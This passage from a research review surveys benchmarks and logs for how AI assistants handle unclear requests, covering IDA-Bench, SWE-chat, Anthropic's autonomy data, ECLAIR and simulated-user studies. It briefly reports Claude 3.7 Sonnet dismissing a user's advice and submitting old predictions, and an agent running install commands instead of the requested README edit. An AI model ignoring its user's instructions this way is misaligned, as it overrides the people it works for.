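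*Are Large Language Models Ready for Multi-Turn Tabular Data Analysis?* (Li, Huo and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version, with 1,013 conversations from the same simulated company. Data analysts who studied the material found it diverse and of high quality, but it could be both without resembling what people ask when they need a result.

### IDA-Bench: instructions taken from notebooks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) based *IDA-Bench* on analyses that people had carried out. They criticise Tapilot-Crossing for using tasks written by language models, and for focusing on vague requests when much of data analysis depends on personal judgement. They interviewed four professionals: a finance chief, an economist, a psychology researcher and a kidney specialist. From these interviews and other sources, they conclude that data cleaning relies heavily on experience. An analyst might reasonably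 delete a faulty value or replace it with an average, but the two choices can lead to different conclusions. An analyst may also set the limits for outliers only after seeing how the values are distributed.

The researchers collected 15,108 notebooks (documents that combine code with its output) posted on Kaggle in the 90 days before May 2025. Automatic filtering and scoring reduced these to 100, and manual review to 25. Each became a task, such as predicting whether it will rain in Australia the next day. A language model summarised each notebook author's decisions as six to ten "insights". One insight in the rain task is to fill in missing measurements using data from the same location and month.

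Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the user and has the goal and the insights. It gives instructions step by step, but goes into detail only when the agent asks for guidance or does something that contradicts an insight. An agent can therefore get information without asking, by taking a wrong step that the user then corrects. The user also proposes next steps and approves the agent's plans. The agent succeeds if its predictions are at least as good as those of the original notebook.

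The next table also counts near misses, where the agent fell short by less than 5 percent of the gap between the notebook's score and a perfect score.

| Agent | Matched the notebook | Matched or nearly matched | Valid submission | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 64% | 88% | 18.2 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 68% | 96% | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | 56% | 100% | 5.3 |
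| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 56% | 96% | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 32% | 68% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 4% | 4% | 12% | 9.7 |

These models are all from 2024 or 2025, and the 40 percent figure represents only ten tasks. The results also vary between attempts. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks in a single attempt but on only 5 percent in all three attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet often went ahead without its user's input. In one task, it dismissed the user's text-processing advice and submitted predictions from an earlier model. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept asking for approval and sometimes failed because it reached the limit of 30 exchanges. This may be partly because the instructions told every agent to get explicit confirmation before making significant changes to the data. Both models matched the notebook on ten tasks, so the success rate alone cannot distinguish an agent that ignores its user from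 one that consults the user too often.

Missing information explains only some of the failures. In another experiment, a simulated user gave DeepSeek-V3 precise instructions a little at a time. Together, the instructions were enough to reproduce the notebook's approach, but the agent matched the notebook on only about 40 percent of 21 tasks, compared with 24 percent of the full set under the usual conditions.

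*IDA-Bench* preserves analysts' real decisions but not how they reached them. Its builders removed code that did not contribute directly to the final result, including intermediate charts, although those charts may have led the notebook's author to a decision. They also tested a "gatekeeper", a model that corrects the simulated user when it departs from the notebook, for instance by suggesting an additional algorithm. This makes the test more consistent, but a real analyst might well suggest another algorithm after seeing a disappointing result.

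### Sorting the gaps in one request

Suppose the manager of a small chain of shops uploads a file and types "analyse sales trends". The file has one row per order, from January 2023 to 12 November 2026, with the date, shop, product group, amount paid and any refund. The request leaves at least eight things open.

| Gap | What settles it | Can an injected gap with a stored answer represent it? |
|---|---|---|
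| Which period does the file cover? | The data | Only as a case where asking is unnecessary |
| Is the last month complete? | The data: it stops on 12 November | Only as a case where asking is unnecessary |
| Daily, monthly or yearly totals? | Convention: months suit a file of nearly four years | Only as a case where asking is unnecessary |
| How should the analysis treat the Christmas peak? | Convention: compare each month with the same month a year earlier | Only as a case where asking is unnecessary |
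| Should sales exclude refunds? | The user, who knows how the company reports sales | Yes |
| Should the totals include a shop that opened in 2025? | The user, who knows whether the report is about the whole chain or the older shops | Yes |
| Should one huge order in March 2025 count? | Nobody yet: the manager may not know that it distorts the trend | No |
| Which product group deserves a closer look? | Nobody yet: it depends on what the overview shows | No |

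Injection works well for the question about refunds. A benchmark builder can take a request for sales "after refunds", delete those two words and store them as the simulated user's answer. *Ambig-DS* similarly hides which column to predict.

A builder could also delete "by month", but rewarding a model for asking about it would encourage over-asking. Filters can remove many such gaps. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) describes a filter for questions from BIRD, which come with hints. The builders withhold the hints and keep a question only if at least one of two models fails without them and succeeds with them. A stronger model might still fill some of the remaining gaps by itself. Another part of the same benchmark includes 49 unambiguous questions as controls for over-asking.

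The same gap can fall into different groups depending on what information the assistant has. If the manager had also uploaded the company's reporting rules, the assistant could look up how to treat refunds and would have no reason to ask.

The last two gaps are like the undecided cut-off for "low-budget" films, and a stored answer would misrepresent them. A test would have to accept several analyses to give credit to an assistant that showed the trend with and without the March order. Gomm and colleagues recommend judging whether an interpretation is valid instead of requiring a single correct one. They note that two benchmarks, KramaBench and BLADE, already compare answers with a set of prepared solutions, but that such sets leave out some reasonable choices.

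## Unclear requests in real use

The manager's request to "analyse sales trends" is invented, including the details it leaves out. To learn what people actually leave unclear, researchers need requests written for purposes other than testing clarification. They have looked for these in older benchmarks, whose builders assumed that each question had one answer, and in logs of people using deployed assistants.

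### Benchmarks that were meant to be clear

In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) searched for unclear questions in four sets that researchers use to test factual knowledge. They sampled 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and took all 824 from FRAMES. Natural Questions, like AmbigQA, consists of Google searches. People wrote the questions in the other three sets for quizzes or testing.

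The question in the paper's title comes from Natural Questions. It does not specify the championship, the measure of "richest", or the date. The recorded answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, probably because English football's second division is called the Championship. The researchers use "underspecified" for any question that does not have exactly one interpretation, including ambiguous questions.

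To find such questions automatically, they had ten open models label 855 questions from CLAMBER, IN3 and a third dataset, CoCoNot, and compared the results with the existing labels. Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, did best, matching the existing labels on 71 percent of these questions and on 77 percent of another 150 whose labels an author trained in linguistics had checked. Qwen3-4B then flagged 15.9 percent of the questions in TriviaQA and 53.4 percent of those in FRAMES, with the other two sets in between.

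These shares are rough. The classifier misjudged 29 percent of the 855 questions, nearly twice the share it flagged in TriviaQA. The researchers also chose it partly for its agreement with CLAMBER, where GPT-4 wrote many of the unclear requests, so this measure of natural ambiguity depends partly on injected ambiguity.

Some of the flagged questions are clear requests. One FRAMES question is who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier flagged it because accounts of the father's death differ, but the person asking could not settle that historical dispute.

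GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower on the flagged questions than on the rest in all four sets. Flagged questions might simply be harder, so the researchers ran a controlled rewrite. A model used the classifier's reasons and the recorded answer to add the missing details to each flagged question without changing the answer. GPT-4o answered Gemini's rewrites, and Gemini answered GPT-4o's. The scores in the table measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the recorded answer.

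| Question set | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% | 57.3% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% | 51.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 46.5% |

Scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the gain an upper bound, because a rewriter that knows the answer can give hints. They checked that the rewrites shared few words with the answers, but a hint can avoid those words, as when adding that an Abu Dhabi group owns the club points to Manchester City. They rewrote only flagged questions. Rewriting clear questions the same way would have shown how much of the gain comes from hints.

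Rewriting can also hide a faulty question. One HotpotQA item asks for the code name of a landing barge that served hot meals, and the recorded answer is Operation Neptune, the naval part of the Normandy landings. No clarification from a user would make that answer correct, but a rewriter that has seen the answer can change the question to fit it.

The experiment is still good evidence that unclear questions lower scores on tests that were supposed to be clear. It is weaker evidence of how many such questions there are, and three of the four sets provide little information about what people ask when they need an answer themselves.

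### How developers work with coding agents

Logs of software work come closer to that. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed a tool from Entire.io that records their work with coding agents and stores the record beside the code. The first version of the dataset, from April 2026, has nearly 6,000 sessions and 63,000 user prompts, and about 85 percent of its data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By September the dataset had grown to about 18,000 sessions from 589 users.

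A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved:

- An **expert nitpicker** keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the details of the agent's work.
- A **vague requester** gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent.
- A **mind changer** switches to a different goal partway through.

Expert nitpickers were the most common type. They accounted for 47 percent of "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code the developer saved to the project. Mind changers made up 5 percent of these sessions and 10 percent of the others.

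The labels are approximate. Two people independently sorted 90 sessions and agreed on 79 percent of them, and the model matched their final labels in 69 percent of a sample of 100. The model was also instructed to choose "vague requester" when a user mostly types short commands, confirms things or picks from options. A developer who answers "yes" to a series of good proposals would count as vague, so the share of vague requesters doesn't measure how many requests were unclear.

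The prevalence of nitpickers matters more for clarification tests because many of these developers stated requirements unprompted, after seeing what the agent had produced. In most such tests, the user knows every requirement at the start and reveals one only when the agent asks.

Baumann and colleagues also counted corrections by turn, where a turn is one user prompt and everything the agent does in response. In the first version, users interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns and pushed back afterwards in 39 percent, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting that it didn't work. The September version gives a combined rate of 50.2 percent. In the first version, front-end work, which covers what the user of a program sees, had the highest pushback rate, at 75 percent. People may find it hard to say how a page should look until they see one, but agents may also be worse at this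 work.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 1.4 percent of turns in the first version of the paper and in 3.0 to 3.2 percent in the September version. This probably doesn't mean that the agent learned to ask more, because the rate was fairly stable from January to September, according to the later version. In the newer data, agents asked more often when the user wanted code written (6.8 percent of turns) than when the user wanted it explained or tested (2.7 percent).

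Many corrections have nothing to do with an unclear request, so the two figures don't show that agents should have asked in most of the turns that users corrected. In one session, the user made a clear request to update a README file, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

The instructions for labelling pushback count several different situations as corrections. In "I said X not Y", the agent ignored something it had been told. In "actually the API uses POST not GET", the user supplies a fact that the agent could have asked for or looked up. In "on second thought, skip the tests", the user has changed their mind. Only the API example is plausibly a missed question. The paper doesn't report how many corrections are of each kind.

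### Two counts of how often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's own study of the same agent, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), seems to contradict *SWE-chat*. It reports, with a chart based on 500,000 sessions, that Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by Cosmic, a company that sells AI agents, gives the chart's values for the most complex goals. Claude Code asked a question in 16.4 percent of turns, and people interrupted it in 7.1 percent.

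| | *SWE-chat* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Developers who chose to publish their sessions | Users of Claude Code in general |
| Period | January to September 2026 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Turns with a question | 1.4% (April version), 3.0–3.2% (September version), all turns | 16.4%, most complex goals only |
| Turns with an interruption | 5% (April version), all turns | 7.1%, most complex goals only |
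| Median length of a turn | Under a minute | About 45 seconds |

Part of the gap arises because the 16.4 percent covers only turns on the hardest work, while *SWE-chat* averages over all turns, including many quick requests. Anthropic says that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so its rate on the simplest must be below 8.2 percent. If "more than twice" means two to three times, that rate is about 5 to 8 percent, which is still higher than either average in *SWE-chat*, so the choice of turns can't explain the whole difference.

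Anthropic found that new users interrupt in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. In the first version of *SWE-chat*, the rate was between 3.3 and 6.0 percent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two studies roughly agree on interruptions and on the length of a typical turn, so they probably count turns in much the same way, and the rest of the difference probably comes from what they count as asking.

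Anthropic had Claude explain why the agent had stopped in a sample of turns, and the reasons include requests for passwords and approval. *SWE-chat* gives AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a question and possible answers, as an example of how agents ask. If its count relies on that tool, it misses any question that the agent types at the end of an ordinary reply. Its first version lists 2,171 uses of the tool, or about 3.4 for every 100 prompts, which is more than twice the reported 1.4 percent of turns. Some turns may contain several questions, but the difference shows how much the rate can depend on the way questions are counted.

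The users also differ. Developers who adopt a new logging tool early may give more precise instructions than the average user, leaving less to ask about. Baumann and colleagues call the difference from Anthropic's result surprising and don't explain it.

Studies differ on whether the agent asks more often than users interrupt. In *SWE-chat*, both are much rarer than corrections made after the agent has finished. Anthropic's comparison leaves out these later corrections.

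### What the agent asks about

Anthropic also grouped the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns. The percentages below are shares of stops, not turns, and the listed reasons cover 92 percent of stops.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Could a test create this by making the request vaguer? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Sometimes, but the options may become apparent only after the agent has read the code |
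| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | No, the user has to run something or report what happened |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes |
| To request passwords, tokens or access | 12% | No, the request is clear but the agent can't carry it out |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | No, the agent knows what to do and needs permission |

For the most complex goals, the third row would make up 0.13 × 16.4 = 2.1 percent of turns if the mix of reasons is the same as elsewhere.

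A test built only on vague wording therefore represents about one in eight of the times this agent turned to its user. The share rises to 48 percent if every choice between approaches also counts as a gap in the request. This supports Dutta and colleagues' objection about coverage with much more evidence than they offered, but the evidence comes from software work, not data analysis. A data analyst's assistant would probably need to ask for passwords less often and for definitions more often.

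Choices between approaches fit badly even in HiL-Bench, which has one exact answer for each gap, because a developer choosing between a quick repair and a thorough one may accept either. Users do seem to want a say in these choices. In a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70 percent of the decisions about planning but only about 20 percent of the decisions about carrying out the plan.

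The 13 percent may understate how often vague requests need a question, since the table covers only questions that the agent asked. An agent without a password has to stop, but one with a vague request can pick a meaning and carry on, and the tests with injected ambiguity found that agents usually do. The log would then contain no stop. Another limitation is that Claude produced the categories, and Anthropic's staff merged and renamed some of them without being able to read the underlying sessions, for privacy reasons.

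People's reasons for interrupting Claude give some evidence of the questions it failed to ask. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 percent because the user wanted to change the requirements. Users could have given some of the missing context or corrections in answer to a question, but the breakdown doesn't show how often.

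Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. One example is a planning mode, in which the agent presents a plan before it changes any code. A high rate of asking could therefore reflect the software around the model as much as the model's judgement, as the comparison of agent software on AM-Bench also suggested.

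### Queries from business users and searchers

Business software is closer to the data work that ConDABench represents. In *ECLAIR*, Murzaku, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied queries that customers had typed into the AI assistant of Adobe Experience Platform, which companies use to manage data about their own customers. They argue that synthetic datasets can't reproduce how unpredictable such queries are. A companion paper, also called *ECLAIR* (2025), adds that these datasets miss the range of ambiguities in real use.

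The published examples partly support them. One user typed only "abc123", the anonymised name of some item in the system, without saying what they wanted to know about it. Another asked, "Which sandbox is this referencing?", with nothing for "this" to refer to. GPT-4o's rewrites of trivia questions never look like this, because they are complete, grammatical sentences with a detail missing. Other examples, such as a request to show customer segments "over time" that doesn't specify a period, would fit easily into CLAMBER.

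Some of the ambiguity comes from the company's database rather than the user's wording. A user who asks about "TEST" may have both a dataset and a customer segment with that name. ECLAIR, the system the paper describes, therefore runs separate checks for unclear sentences, queries that could concern more than one Adobe product, and names that match several records. A language model then uses the results to either write a clarifying question or let the query through. For "TEST", the user sees buttons for the dataset and the segment.

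For the evaluation, the researchers took a sample of real queries, filled in missing details from the chat history where possible, and removed queries that an existing detector classified as clear, which left 100. Because of this filter, the sample shows how people's judgement compares with the detector's, but not what share of all queries is ambiguous. Three annotators looked at each query, and others joined in when they disagreed. The paper doesn't state how many queries they thought needed a question, but its precision and recall figures imply 72 or 74, depending on which of the two tested systems is used for the calculation. The detector had thus flagged more than a quarter of the sample unnecessarily, including the query "What is my largest audience".

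The same figures make it possible to reconstruct what each system did. The older method is a prompt for GPT-3.5 with ten worked examples.

| Outcome on 100 queries | Older method | ECLAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, and a question was needed | 60 | 47 |
| Asked unnecessarily | 22 | 5 |
| Failed to ask when needed | 12 | 27 |
| Rightly did not ask | 6 | 21 |

Murzaku and colleagues wanted high precision because they believed that unnecessary questions would annoy customers. ECLAIR raised precision from 73 to 90 percent, but it missed more than twice as many needed questions, and F1 for needed questions fell from 0.78 to 0.75. A system that asked about all 100 queries would have scored about 0.84, higher than either system, but it would have been a bad product. A company that deploys an assistant may therefore reasonably prefer a system that scores lower on a benchmark's usual measure. Adobe's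 researchers also tried having the assistant answer first and mention the possible ambiguity at the end, which would not earn credit on most clarification tests.

Lee and colleagues looked for one kind of unclear query in a collection of 10.4 million web search queries. These queries were malformed or referred to something they didn't identify, much like "abc123" and "this" in Adobe's examples. They used simple rules to pick out 124,000 candidates. Reviewers checked 6,336 of these and confirmed that 1,511, or 24 percent, were unclear. If the same share of all the candidates is unclear, the collection contains about 30,000 such queries, or 0.3 percent.

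Lee and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity prevalent in practice. Their numbers show that a large collection contains many cases, but not that a typical query is ambiguous in this way. The rules must also miss some cases, and they don't cover well-formed questions with several meanings, such as one about the capital of Georgia. The 0.3 percent is therefore compatible with the much higher share in AmbigQA, whose workers looked for every possible reading.

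Measured rates of ambiguous queries in deployed text-to-SQL systems are hard to find. Gomm and colleagues write that studies of real-world systems found a large share of queries to be ambiguous, but they give no percentage. A percentage would also need a stated standard, because the rate for the same query log could be high or low depending on whether the people labelling it can see the tables, the company's definitions and the earlier conversation.

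### Reading a missing question in a log

A log records how often an agent asks questions but not how often a question is needed, so a low rate of asking doesn't by itself show that the agent asks too little. Suppose the agent asks in 3 percent of turns. If a question is needed in 10 percent of turns, the agent's recall is at most 30 percent. If a question is needed in only 3 percent, the agent could be asking at exactly the right moments.

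The rest of a conversation is only partial evidence of whether the assistant understood the request. Users may correct a wrong assumption if they notice it, but otherwise they will accept the result. If an assistant counted refunds as sales and the shop manager passed the chart on to the owner, the record would look like a success. *SWE-chat* has a similar problem in measuring how much of the agents' code people keep. Developers kept 59 percent of it in vibe coding sessions and 38 percent when they wrote part of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could mean better code or less careful checking.

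Some of the worst failures never enter the data. Entire.io's tool publishes a session together with the code it produced, so sessions in which the developer gave up and saved nothing are usually missing. These may include sessions where a wrong guess at the start ruined an afternoon's work, and such cases would show the value of asking a question.

Logs also don't record what the user intended, which a benchmark builder knows by design. When a developer writes "make it faster" and accepts the first change, a reader of the session can't tell whether they had a particular speed in mind, would have been happy with several results, or had not thought about it. A question would have been useful in the first case and perhaps only a nuisance in the second. The annotators of Adobe's queries had the chat history and could bring in a fourth or fifth colleague to settle a disagreement, but they still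 had to infer what the user meant.

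## Synthetic requests and simulated users compared with real ones

Logs of real requests rarely show what each user meant, so most clarification tests use synthetic requests, simulated users or both. A few studies have compared these with real requests and users. In the closest comparisons, synthetic requests were hard to tell from real ones, but simulated users differed from people in ways that changed test scores.

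### Telling synthetic requests from real ones

One way to compare two sets of requests is to train a classifier to tell them apart. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) does this with a shopping game. A user refers to an object in a shop, such as "that jacket", and the assistant has a list of the objects the user might mean. It can ask about features such as brand or price before it names one. The episodes treated as real come from SIMMC 2.1, a research dataset of shopping dialogues rather than records of actual customers.

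Few real episodes needed several questions (only 162 of the 11,082 training episodes needed exactly three), so the researchers made 18,600 synthetic episodes. They took real ambiguous requests, kept the scene, conversation and wording, and changed only the list of candidate objects and the object the user meant.

The classifier used counts of words and pairs of neighbouring words in everything the assistant would read. The researchers trained it on 80 percent of the episodes and used it to score the rest. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. As a control, they split the real episodes at random into two groups and trained the classifier to tell those apart.

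| Episodes compared | Real vs synthetic | Control: real vs real |
|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous episodes | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Needing one question | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Needing two questions | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Needing three questions | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Khebour and Krishnaswamy attribute most of the 0.70 to depth, the number of questions an episode needs. They designed the synthetic episodes to be deeper, and deeper episodes list more candidates (a median of 7, compared with 4), which a word counter can easily detect. Among episodes of equal depth, the AUC was only 0.06 to 0.09 above the control.

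Some of the remaining difference is in the wording. 35 percent of the synthetic requests name a type, colour or pattern, compared with 53 percent of the real ones. The researchers reused requests without changing their wording, so the difference comes from which ones they reused. Long candidate lists usually belong to vague requests, and a single request could supply up to 20 synthetic episodes at each depth. A synthetic set can therefore be vaguer than its source even when a person wrote every sentence in it.

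This test doesn't show whether requests reworded by a model look natural. Wen and colleagues tested that more directly by having GPT-4o distinguish rewritten research questions from people's own. GPT-4o was right 58 and 54 percent of the time, which is comparable to an AUC of about 0.58 and 0.54. The test covered 486 rewrites, but the two questions in each pair came from the same person and topic, so it compared only wording. It could not show whether a whole set of rewrites has the same mix of topics and lengths as real requests.

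Two studies of assistants that search a document collection before answering found large differences between real and synthetic sets of queries, although neither study is about ambiguity. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 queries from a deployed system with three synthetic sets. Only 21 percent of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and 8.8 percent were single words. Queries written by GPT-5.2 averaged 21.5 words, about three times the real average of 7.0. A synthetic set of keyword queries averaged 6.5 words, but only 0.2 percent were single words. Very short queries probably leave the most unsaid, so a synthetic set can match the real average length and still lack many of the requests that most need clarification.

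*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared generated questions with ones collected in a survey. Many of the survey questions were about class schedules, exam deadlines and forms, and they often led to the same few pages. A system that answered every question with the five most popular pages would score 0.545 on the survey questions and 0.233 on the generated ones. The score of any strategy that ignores the question, such as always asking on a clarification test, depends on the mix of items.

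### Generated questions that were clear after all

A request can look natural and still fail as a test item because it isn't ambiguous. *A Small Model Asks Better*, a paper by IBM researchers, used a large language model, Mistral-Large-3, to add a final question to existing conversations. The researchers instructed the model to write questions that could refer to several things already mentioned, then reviewed the results by hand and found that many were clear. For example, "Which one has the best battery life?" sounds vague, but it asks for a comparison of all the products under discussion.

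The researchers kept 821 of these clear questions as "hard negatives", items that look ambiguous but need no clarification. They don't report how many questions the model wrote or what share they rejected. The test portion of their dataset contains 79 hard negatives and 58 ambiguous questions from the same process, so 58 percent of the generated questions in it were clear. This is only a rough estimate of the rejection rate, because the researchers may have discarded other questions or kept more of one kind.

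The next table uses their results to estimate what would have happened without the review. It covers these 137 questions and compares a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset with three models that received only instructions.

| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged (of 58) | Clear questions flagged (of 79) | Score if all 137 counted as ambiguous | Score after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
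| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 41 | 70% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50 | 27 | 56% | 74% |
| Trained 3B model | 49 | 3 | 38% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 6 | 30% | 79% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks last after review but would have ranked first without it, partly because it chose to ask for clarification on half of the clear questions. A benchmark can therefore reward over-asking if it counts questions as ambiguous just because the model that wrote them labeled them that way.

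On the full test set, which also includes ordinary clear questions and ambiguous ones written by people, the trained model was right 96.6 percent of the time, GPT-4o 79.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.1 percent. Leaving the hard negatives out of a similar small model's training cut its accuracy on hard negatives in the test from 87.3 to 35.4 percent. With the full training data, that model also scored 92.6 percent on banking and 90.2 percent on telecommunications, two subjects it had not trained on. But the new test questions came from the same process, so this doesn't show that the skill carries over to natural ambiguity.

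Some hard negatives are debatable. Two of the researchers labelled 80 sampled items separately and disagreed on four, all of them among the 20 hard negatives. The trained model had also learned the dataset's conventions from thousands of examples, whereas the other models had only a written description of the task.

### Simulated users compared with people

Two studies had people play the customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that normally uses simulated users. In each task, the customer wants something such as a refund or a new flight, and the agent has to change the company's records correctly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 31 models playing the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used participants from four countries to test whether a simulated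 user represents some groups better than others.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 451 in the United States | About 340 in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Tasks done by people | 165, airline and retail | 18, retail, three at each of six levels of difficulty |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Agent's success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
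| Agent's success with simulated users | Above 63.6% with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% | 50% on average, because of how the researchers chose the tasks |

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, simulated users gave more information at the start, wrote longer messages and complained less than real users did. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1 percent had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed just a name and postcode when asked for identification, and later answered "I am not sure" to a question about the order. That conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the same customer and wrote in full sentences.

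Zhou and colleagues scored simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched real users in behaviour, success rates and ratings of the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation scored lower than most general-purpose models. Agents succeeded less often with these four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to these models' trouble following the task instructions.

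Seshadri and colleagues first ran all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the user. The same agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and in 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two equally good agents tested with different simulated users could therefore seem to differ by nearly 9 points.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" that makes agents look better than they are, but Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users can either understate or overstate an agent's success. On tasks that the agent had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with people.

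The underestimate on the hardest tasks may partly result from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted them. They ran each task five times with a simulated user and put those with no successes in the hardest group. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent has a 0.8⁵ = 33 percent chance of failing all five times, and the model would probably do better on further attempts with the same simulated user. Luck in the sorting doesn't easily explain the overestimate on moderate tasks. The simulated average over all retail tasks was 67.8 percent, so further attempts at tasks in the 60 percent group should on average have gone slightly better, not much worse.

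The studies' average results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The six difficulty levels run from 0 to 100 percent, so the average success rate with simulated users in the second study is 50 percent, about 5 points above the result with US participants. Among those participants, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average nearly matched the first group's rate but overestimated the second's by more than 10 points. Among younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates were between 43.5 and 46.2 percent.

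Screening may explain some of the remaining difference. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 check each human conversation, and kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions and taken the survey seriously. This probably removed some conversations that failed because of the user. In a sample of 45 failed human conversations, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for 62 percent and the agent alone for 24 percent. In failed simulated conversations, they blamed the agent more often (49 percent) than the user (40 percent). Without the screening, Zhou and colleagues might have found a larger gap.

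Telling simulated users to behave more like people had mixed effects. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It revealed less at the start but hedged about twice as often as people, and its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had some success with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the error for groups the simulated user had represented badly.

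In both studies, people played customers by following written instructions. The instructions gave them most of the facts, and they hadn't lost any money or luggage of their own. Real customers may know less and be less patient, so the gap between simulated and real users could be even wider.

### How simulated users affect clarification tests

Tests with injected gaps and tests built from real analyses both depend on simulated users. *LHAW* gives its simulated user the deleted text, HiL-Bench returns prepared answers, and ConDABench's user consults the program that produced the result. Building a task from a real analysis therefore doesn't make the replies realistic.

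Simulated users who have been given the missing details always know the answer when asked about them, and usually state it clearly. Real users may give partial or wrong answers, or say they are not sure, which makes each question less useful. Suppose that asking raises an agent's success rate from 40 to 70 percent when every reply is usable. If only 60 percent of real replies are usable and the others leave success at 40 percent, the gain falls from 30 points to 18.

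Simulated users can also understate the value of asking. HiL-Bench's user rejects as irrelevant some reasonable questions that people can often answer. Simulated users that volunteer details make asking look less necessary than it is, although all three benchmarks try to prevent this.

Neither study measured these effects on a clarification benchmark. Each also had people talk to only one agent, so the results show that tests with simulated users can give the wrong success rate for an agent, but not whether they rank agents in the wrong order. The closest evidence on ranking comes from BIRD-Interact, where results with simulated users correlated fairly strongly with results with human experts, but those experts were playing the role of database users rather than asking for something they needed themselves.

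### Do results carry over from injected to natural ambiguity?

No study seems to have been designed to compare how the same models rank on injected and natural ambiguity. Two papers from the earlier sections still provide suitable scores, because they report results for several methods on more than one dataset.

Lee and colleagues tested nine ways of detecting ambiguity on QuireQA, their own benchmark, and on the TriviaQA questions that Kim and colleagues had made vague using GPT-4o. The part of QuireQA used here is mostly natural. About 57 percent of its ambiguous questions come from AmbigQA, and the rest concern names that several things share. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. The "average" columns give the mean of the F1 scores for ambiguous and clear questions.

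| Method | F1, ambiguous: QuireQA | F1, ambiguous: rewritten TriviaQA | Average: QuireQA | Average: rewritten TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHIVE (Lee and colleagues' method) | 61.3 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| APA | 50.9 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Frequency of different answers | 49.7 | 66.7 | 24.9 | 33.3 |
| Entropy of answers | 49.7 | 66.8 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Simulated user intentions | 48.7 | 71.1 | 32.3 | 65.4 |
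| Prompt that mentions ambiguity | 45.3 | 65.8 | 57.3 | 63.9 |
| Reasoning with a list of ambiguity types | 45.3 | 69.7 | 57.6 | 66.0 |
| Answer first, then judge | 34.5 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 66.9 |
| Plain question-answering prompt | 3.7 | 25.3 | 36.3 | 42.5 |

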